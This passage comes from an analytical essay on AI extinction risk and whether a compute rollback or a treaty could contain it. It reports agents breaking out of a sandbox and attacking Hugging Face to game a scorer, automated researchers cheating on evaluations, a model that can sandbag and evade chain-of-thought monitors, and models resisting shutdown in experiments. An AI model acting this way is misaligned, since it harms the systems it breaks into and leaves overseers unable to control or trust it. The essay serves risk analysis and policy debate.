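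This is encouraging, but the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of benchmarks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could train a much more capable successor. The researchers also used the same auditing tool to choose the best training data and to measure the result, which made this test less independent than the ones on the small models.

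A model might also behave well only when it recognises a test. Chen and colleagues tried to guard against this in the Opus experiment by rejecting training that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested. That helps stop training from making the problem worse, but it doesn't prove that a model that scores well would behave equally well outside a test.

Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers also cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but a few tried to disguise forbidden training data. The paper doesn't rely on any result produced by cheating. Chen and colleagues warn, however, that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder might tamper with the evaluation itself.

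Their results apply only to failures that researchers already know how to measure. They didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test, so an automated researcher would have no score to improve.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face. They obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

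Two researchers from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it.

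Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, and there is no sign that they wanted to hurt people. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, but they rarely gave up. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Some agents reasoned that the attack was outside their instructions and joined in anyway, while others refused.

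Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says the agents worked hard to fool the automated scorer but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The incident is therefore poor evidence that AI systems already want to overthrow people, but much better evidence for a less dramatic part of the extinction argument, that a capable system may break important rules because doing so seems useful for its task.

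Training may have made the problem worse. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The training then rewarded some of that cheating. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased during the run. Shaping a model's behaviour through training can therefore teach it to misbehave if developers reward success without noticing how the model achieved it. Groups of agents may be a particular problem. Anthropic research found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

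The incident is weaker evidence of how well safeguards work when developers use them, because OpenAI had left many of its usual ones off. It later found that running the models with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software could reduce their tendency to break into systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

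These claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them about its own safeguards, and it had improved its monitoring after studying the attack. A known attack is easier to detect than a new kind. The independent investigators couldn't settle the matter because their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how effective the safeguards were. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous record of the attack, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

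Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier warning signs. In late May, for example, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access. Better monitoring would have helped little if nobody had responded to it. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the most suspicious activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

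One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. Fixing one company's test environment would do little to stop agents running elsewhere.

### Better behaviour and less visible reasoning

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, shows that safety can improve in one respect and get worse in another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra stayed within its instructions better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra triggered about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour. It also resisted jailbreaks and hidden instructions better.

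Astra is also more dangerous when it does misbehave. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Halving the rate of misbehaviour therefore doesn't necessarily halve the risk. If failures became half as common but each did three times as much damage, the expected damage would rise by half.

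Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor. Models such as Astra write out a chain of thought as they work through a problem, which developers check for signs of cheating or deception. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well this works compared with previous models.

OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught and sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. This doesn't mean that Astra hides its intentions in ordinary use. OpenAI found no evidence that it conceals reasoning inside ordinary text, and says the danger may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

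Even so, the finding makes the fall in warnings harder to interpret, since the monitor may have missed more misbehavior. Astra's better results on other alignment tests suggest that it does misbehave less, but those tests would be less reassuring if a future model deliberately underperformed or behaved well during them.

Competition could make this worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, a design in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

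### Safeguards that fail together

No single safety technique is reliable enough to prevent every disaster, so developers usually combine several, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Its value depends on whether the safeguards fail for different reasons.

Suppose a system has three safeguards, each of which fails in 10 per cent of dangerous situations, and a disaster happens only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster in a dangerous situation is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If they always fail together, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as with one safeguard.

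Real safeguards probably fall somewhere between failing independently and always failing together. Suppose three safeguards each fail in 10 per cent of dangerous situations. A single cause, such as a model that hides its intentions, defeats all three in 5 per cent of situations, and they fail independently in the rest. The chance that all three fail is then slightly more than 5 per cent, about 50 times what it would be if they were fully independent. Adding seven more safeguards with the same weakness would barely reduce that chance. More generally, if a shared cause defeats every safeguard with probability c, and each of n safeguards otherwise fails independently with probability r, the chance of total failure is c + (1 − c)r^n. Adding safeguards shrinks only the second term, so the chance of total failure never falls below c.

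In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for shared weaknesses in seven alignment techniques. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In another, an AI system that follows written rules gives the feedback instead. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and adjusts patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty.

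The other two techniques would require a bigger change in how developers build AI. Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a difficult task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then uses the combined result to train a stronger system.

| Condition | Techniques that might fail | Unclear |
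|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | Scientist AI |
| A model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering | None |
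| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour in many others | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | None |
| Checking work is no easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | None |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

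The cheapest techniques have nearly the same weaknesses, so combining them may add much less protection than their number suggests. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. If they could be combined, only the last condition in the table would clearly defeat both. But nobody had shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they don't measure how often any of these conditions occurs. Two techniques might share a weakness that hardly ever matters. The paper is also inconsistent about iterated amplification. According to its table, deception and collusion wouldn't defeat the technique, but according to the text they might. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and testing, which could catch some of the failures. Their conclusion that shared weaknesses are common is reasonable, but it doesn't establish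 how likely a catastrophe is.

The Hugging Face attack is an example of safeguards failing together. The models went beyond the limits of their task, the barriers around them failed, and the monitoring that might have detected this wasn't running. These failures were connected because OpenAI was deliberately testing what the models could do with fewer safeguards. That decision both created the opportunity for misbehavior and removed some of the means of stopping it.

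Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that better alignment may increase the risk that people misuse AI. A system that reliably does what its user wants is less likely to harm people in pursuit of its own goals, but it is more useful to a dictator or to the doomsday cult in Nielsen's example. They think many current alignment techniques probably involve this trade-off. It isn't inevitable, because developers can also work on making models resist misuse, and governments can limit who controls the most powerful systems. But evidence that a model has become more obedient doesn't by itself establish that the total risk of extinction has fallen.

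### Whether success will carry over to superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all the favourable results and still expect a superintelligence to kill everyone. A system that behaves well while people can easily switch it off might stop behaving well once it could defeat them, and no test on a weaker system would fully reproduce that situation.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend another step in the argument, that a misaligned system far more capable than people would probably seek power and resources. One objection is that specialised means might achieve the system's goals more efficiently than seeking extreme power. They reply that taking power might be easy for such a system, and that it could use specialised means as well. Another objection is that AI may follow a collection of learned habits instead of consistently pursuing one goal. They reply that a very capable system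 would still be able to plan, and that habits can also lead to power-seeking if training rewards it. They claim only that the argument is credible, and say establishing it would require extensive evidence.

The available evidence is still far from that, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) shows for the claim that AI would resist being switched off. The paper examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown and answered further questions between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

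Much of the models' apparent resistance to shutdown may have come from unclear instructions. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2 per cent for its o3, though it was still 72 per cent for xAI's Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

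Thorstad adds that the experiment involved a single task in which nobody could get hurt. He also points out that an AI system may have several goals, and that many goals would be harder to achieve if humanity died out. A system wouldn't necessarily cause a catastrophe to survive just because survival is useful for one of its goals. These are good reasons not to treat the shutdown experiments as evidence of coming extinction. But the low stakes also limit what optimists can infer from a model that does shut down when asked.

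More hopeful researchers expect developers to be able to extend their methods one step at a time. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including the prominent alignment researcher Jan Leike, had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People would face a similar problem with a superintelligence, because they would be the weaker supervisor. The agents did better than human researchers, and Wen and colleagues concluded that automating this kind of research was already practical.

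If automated alignment research continues to work, each generation of AI could help align the next. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether models that already help build their successors can speed up alignment research to the same extent. The agents Chen and colleagues used could try hundreds of ideas because each one took half an hour to train and the tests were simple. Failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days would take much longer to study, so the researchers fear that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, even if it never stops improving.

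Both sides can expect training to reduce known failures in today's models, so the results from Chen and colleagues don't settle the dispute. They disagree about later generations. Optimists expect methods developed on weaker models to keep working as the gap between supervisor and successor grows, and they expect researchers to find new failures before they become catastrophic. Pessimists think a system could behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed by behaving badly. A long run of good results would support the optimists, but less strongly than it seems, because some dangerous systems would produce the same results.

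Some experiments could still narrow the disagreement. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster to predict the failures of one generation of models from what researchers knew about the previous one. Accurate predictions across several large jumps in capability would give people more reason to trust safety work on the next jump. Researchers could also test whether training still works when the model is much more capable than its supervisor, instead of two points higher on an index. If predictions or supervision kept failing as the capability gap widened, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares.

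Even their pessimism doesn't establish the second premise of the case for rollback, because it concerns current methods. Research could produce better ones if developers had enough time, which depends on whether governments could hold back the most dangerous systems while the research continued.

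## Whether governance can reduce the risk without a rollback

Governance could give safety researchers more time, and it could stop companies from building or releasing systems that nobody has shown to be safe. The third premise of the case for rollback is that governance will not remain effective for as long as the danger lasts. The danger could last for decades, though not necessarily forever.

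### Conditions on building and releasing models

Governments could let AI companies continue if they first meet certain conditions. One condition could be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers already write safety cases in industries where accidents can kill people, and OpenAI called for them in AI in September 2026.

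A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the company, which has to show that its model is safe. Otherwise, a regulator who wants to block the model may have to show that it is dangerous. Suppose a company wants to publish a model and claims that the model can't help an amateur make a pandemic virus. The company might argue that it trained the model to refuse such requests and that nobody can easily undo this training. It would have to support both points with test results, and outside auditors would look for gaps. If the auditors could remove the refusals for a few hundred dollars, the argument would fail and the company could not publish the model.

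Testing can prevent a catastrophe only if somebody has the power to halt development. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains why with a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's "safety range" is the level of capability it can handle safely, and its "capability frontier" is the level it has reached. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. Testing can show that a company is about to exceed its safety range, but this does little good unless somebody can make the company stop.

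Companies have so far relied mostly on their own promises. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For "Critical" capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. But the company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to a passage quoted by AiNews. The promise could therefore weaken when competition is fiercest. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in 2026 is voluntary.

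Laws are harder to drop than voluntary commitments. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Legal rules can also help a cautious company, because its competitors have to bear the same costs. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national rules in the United States, based on what models can do.

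These laws may still apply too late. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the European act and a California law. It describes risk assessments for models OpenAI has released, but only "in some cases" for those it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and a superintelligence could also be dangerous before its maker tried to sell it. An order to withdraw a model from Europe wouldn't stop an American company from training the next one in the United States.

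Outside auditors need legal powers too, because in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both limited what outside investigators could examine or publish. A law could give auditors access to the evidence they need and forbid a company to continue training until the auditors had seen it.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object that regulators don't know how to align advanced AI any better than companies do. This is true, but a regulator could reject a bad argument that a superintelligence is safe without knowing how to build a safe one. If no company could make a good argument, a strict regulator would in effect impose a halt. The greater danger is that a regulator would accept a convincing but mistaken argument, for instance because a model had behaved well in every test.

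### Company pauses and a slower pace

Slowing down gained some support inside the industry in 2026. In July, employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei later wrote an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI also paused some of its work that year, in two cases for two weeks or less.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pauses that followed the Hugging Face attack. Another pause began in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks.

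| What OpenAI stopped | How long | What OpenAI did in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models that could run code or use the internet in its research clusters | Varied by project | Moved the work to more isolated systems, one project at a time |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Strengthened its research systems, tested them with simulated attacks and extended its monitoring |
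| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Carried out smaller training runs and tests |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Repaired newly found flaws and barred internet access during training |

OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in late October, after training had resumed, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet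 After Cyber Incidents*.

A leading company can stop and repair its systems, but OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. The repairs also dealt mainly with containment, which is a much smaller problem than aligning a superintelligence. Even so, OpenAI says the new security requirements caused great cost and delay. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A competitor that skipped the monitoring could put the money it saved into building a better model.

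An agreement among companies or governments could remove some of this disadvantage. It could also help safety research more than a pause by one company would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. A slower pace would give researchers more time to study those systems and use them for safety research.

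A slowdown by one country would achieve less. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. It also estimated that if China paused too, but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

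### The race argument

The most common objection to slowing down is that whoever stops will lose to whoever continues. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this argument as it applies to countries trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of intellectual work. People who favour racing often think the winner would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it would be powerful enough to dominate the world.

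The table shows the race as those people see it. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to country A and the second is its value to country B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both countries race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

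Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think three of these values are wrong. They lower the value of a race between the two countries from 2 to 1, because haste makes it more likely that AI escapes human control or that one country starts a war to stop the other from winning. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the leader might not be able to dominate a rival that was only slightly behind, and the rival might steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. They raise the value of holding back together from 3 to 5, because the countries could cooperate on safety and would be less likely to fight.

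| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by doing the same as B, whether B holds back or races. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each country has good reason to cooperate as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

Without the last change, A would get either 3 or 0 by holding back and either 3 or 1 by racing, so racing would never be the worse choice. The reply to the race argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that cooperation would bring large benefits.

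Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum care about the order of the values rather than their exact sizes, but the numbers can illustrate how much trust a country would need. Let p be the chance that B holds back. A can expect 5p from holding back and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from racing, so holding back is better if p is greater than one third. Inspections could raise p by making it harder to cheat. Sanctions could make cheating less attractive. If they reduced the value of racing alone from 3 to 1, holding back would be better whenever p was above one fifth.

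The argument for racing is even weaker if superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If a race between both countries is worth less than 0, A should hold back even if it is certain that B will race. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can win such a race, so a government that agreed with them would have no reason to join it and would want to stop the others. But a government that expects to control its superintelligence may still want to build it first.

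Racing can also make a rival more likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum didn't think a full race was under way in 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. They feared that talk of an inevitable race could help start one. The race argument is a good reason to distrust voluntary promises, but it doesn't show that an enforced agreement must fail.

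### A treaty to halt development

The institute's draft, published in November 2025, describes what an enforced agreement might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. They would limit training based on the number of arithmetic operations it takes, a rough measure of how capable the model might become.

| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
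| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Allowed only with approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty | Forbidden above 10^23 operations |
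| Linking chips with more combined power than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared and monitored facilities |

The ban would cover training at the scale developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the leaders in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. The limit on chips is meant to prevent such training in unmonitored buildings. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

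Countries would have 120 days to find and register all their larger groups of chips. Owners could keep the chips and keep running existing services such as ChatGPT. Inspectors would check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training, using cameras, power measurements and repeats of declared work. With 2025 methods, training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Officials would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

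The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100 chips, but might find it quite difficult to locate groups of fewer than 100. A country could therefore hide some chips, though probably not enough to train a leading model with 2025 methods.

More efficient training methods would weaken the protection that a fixed limit on chips provides. The treaty proposal cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip after three years to give the same protection. The treaty would therefore restrict research into more efficient general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips, but not most research on particular applications.

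Verifying the research limits would be harder than counting chips. Inspectors would interview AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. But they concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. If someone found one, monitoring data centres wouldn't be enough.

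Governments would first use diplomacy and sanctions against anyone who broke the rules. As a last resort they could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, even in a country that had never joined. Any member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its larger groups of AI chips and the equipment for making more.

Much of the treaty's design comes from nuclear agreements, whose record is mixed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. The drafters consider a single superintelligence about as dangerous as an all-out nuclear war, so their treaty would have to work better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has. It might not have to work for as long, though, because they would consider lifting the restrictions after alignment researchers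 had years of successful results and experts agreed that their methods worked.

### Intrusive enforcement and concentrated power

A treaty this strict would give governments powers they could abuse. It would ban teaching and publishing forbidden research as well as doing it, and officials would decide what counted as forbidden. They could keep monitoring people who had once worked on advanced AI, much as Krueger suggests monitoring former chip workers. The drafters admit that the treaty could help authoritarian governments. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and international control as safeguards, but a government that already ignores such limits at home might ignore these too.

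The treaty would also concentrate power in the United States and China, which would begin as the only two members of its executive council. Together they could amend the treaty for everyone, while the treaty's other members could only make recommendations. Each could also veto an inspection of a suspicious site, including one on its own territory. The two countries most capable of building a superintelligence would therefore face weaker checks than everyone else and would have to rely heavily on spying on each other.

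The drafters answer that the present course is worse. They say that if a company built a superintelligence and managed to control it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong reply to someone who wants companies to race ahead, but a weaker one to someone who prefers ordinary regulation, or who thinks superintelligence is far off and sees little reason to accept such powers now.

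Military enforcement could also start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal for countries to deter one another by threatening to sabotage or attack dangerous AI projects. One government might wrongly believe that a rival was training a superintelligence in a particular data centre, bomb it and start a nuclear war. They add that an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and they can't say whether the race or the deterrence is more dangerous. Inspections could prevent some mistakes, and the draft treaty would require a country accused of cheating to explain itself within five days.

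### What keeping the chips changes

The main difference between this treaty and a compute rollback is that a country could break the treaty faster. The drafters admit that a country with working data centres might build a superintelligence before anyone could stop it, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more. They accept the greater risk because they think inspectors can track the chips, and because a rollback would deprive people of the benefits of existing AI.

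Governments could reduce this risk without a full compute rollback. Under a proposed treaty, China and the United States could each hold a switch that could permanently disable the other's AI chips. New chips could be designed to stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their permission, or governments could move important data centres to third countries. The treaty also allows some rollback if monitoring fails. Factories would have to stop making AI chips wherever officials couldn't track the chips, and owners would have to switch off chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify.

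No government has agreed to anything like this. The drafters acknowledged in 2025 that the political will was missing and proposed starting with smaller steps, such as emergency hotlines and a joint promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. The United States and China agreed in 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, which could lead to such steps but falls far short of a limit on training.

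This is good evidence that a halt will be difficult to achieve, but it doesn't favour a rollback. The same governments would have to agree to a compute rollback, and they would have to give up more. A country that dismantled its chip factories while a rival kept its own would also be worse off than one that had only paused, because it couldn't restart quickly. Supporters of a compute rollback can reasonably argue that it would be harder to reverse than a moratorium. But their plan also requires governments to keep a strict agreement on AI, so the objection that governments never will applies to both.

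## Whether a rollback could be carried out and would last

If governments agreed to a compute rollback, closing the chip factories would be the easier part, because there are so few of them. Governments would also have to deal with the chips already made and with anyone who tried to make more.

### The chips already in use

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who use this count in *How to Catch a GPU*, think further work could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

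Governments know roughly where most of the computing power went. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made itself. Those two governments could therefore collect most of the world's supply within their own borders.

Any chips that escaped a rollback would eventually wear out, but estimates of how soon vary. A report in Space Daily cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9 per cent, and industry critics who give the chips a realistic life of two or three years. The critics' estimate is partly about price, since a chip loses most of its value when a better one comes out, and no better ones would come out after a rollback. Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip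 from 2020. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also says that many chips from 2023 or earlier are probably still working. If 9 per cent failed each year, 62 per cent would be left after five years and 39 per cent after ten.

China could also go on making chips, but Epoch AI expects Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, to stay short of the specialised memory they need. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei's output below half of Nvidia's.

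These comparisons are reassuring only while Nvidia is producing chips. If every other country closed its chip factories, even a small Chinese output would be the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that already runs on Huawei chips and has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s. At the speeds assumed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, the data centre could do all the calculations used to train DeepSeek-V3 in about half a day. An actual training run would take longer, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that Chinese developers could still train models on Chinese chips, at extra cost, if they couldn't get Western ones.

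### How few chips might be enough

Algorithmic efficiency describes how much computing a developer needs to train a model to a given level of capability. It improves as developers find better training methods and data. If the computing needed falls by a factor of r each year, a model that takes N chips to train today will take N/r^t chips after t years, assuming the same type of chip and training time.

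Suppose a task needs 100,000 chips now and the requirement falls threefold each year. It will need about 33,000 chips after one year, 11,000 after two, 3,700 after three, 1,200 after four and 410 after five.

Threefold a year is a common estimate of algorithmic progress, but a very uncertain one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, all between threefold and fourfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures how quickly the compute needed to match earlier models falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the published figures, whose margins of error range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. It offers a guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and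 fiftyfold.

The table applies some of these rates to the same task. The smallest site that satellites can reliably find has about 10,000 chips, and the draft treaty would allow at most 16 chips outside monitored buildings.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed after five years | Years until 10,000 chips are enough | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 62,000 | 24 | 92 |
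| 3-fold | 410 | 2.1 | 8 |
| 6-fold | 13 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| 10-fold | 1 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 60-fold | Fewer than 1 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The lower rows shouldn't be taken literally, because no trend has to continue that far and a few chips may not have enough memory for a large model. The calculation also concerns a capability people already know how to reach, and nobody knows how many chips a superintelligence would need.

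If 9 per cent of the hidden chips failed each year, the remaining chips could train more capable models than the whole stock could a year earlier, as long as efficiency improved by more than about 1.1-fold a year (1/0.91). Almost every published estimate of efficiency growth is higher than that, which implies that a hidden stock would become more dangerous as it aged.

### Whether progress would slow without compute

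Supporters of a compute rollback can reply that those estimates come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a shortage of compute among the things that could hold back better algorithms.

Some evidence supports this reply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the largest gains appear only in large training runs. Most of the progress it measured came from replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in one that used 30 times as much compute. At small scales, a decade of better algorithms might have reduced the compute needed only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold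 a year. At that rate, the requirement in the example would fall to 10,000 chips in nearly 8 years instead of about 2, and to 16 chips in 29 years instead of 8. However, these experiments were all small, and the conclusions about large models depend on extending the trend across five orders of magnitude.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) is less encouraging. It catalogues 36 innovations used in two leading open models and estimates how much compute their inventors used. By its estimates, about half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. The inventors of the transformer trained it on one machine whose eight chips were together slower than one of today's best gaming cards.

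Barnett counted only published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and many of the later tests that showed an idea worked in large models. But researchers short of compute would use it more carefully. His estimates also show compute requirements rising quickly, and on that trend a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s.

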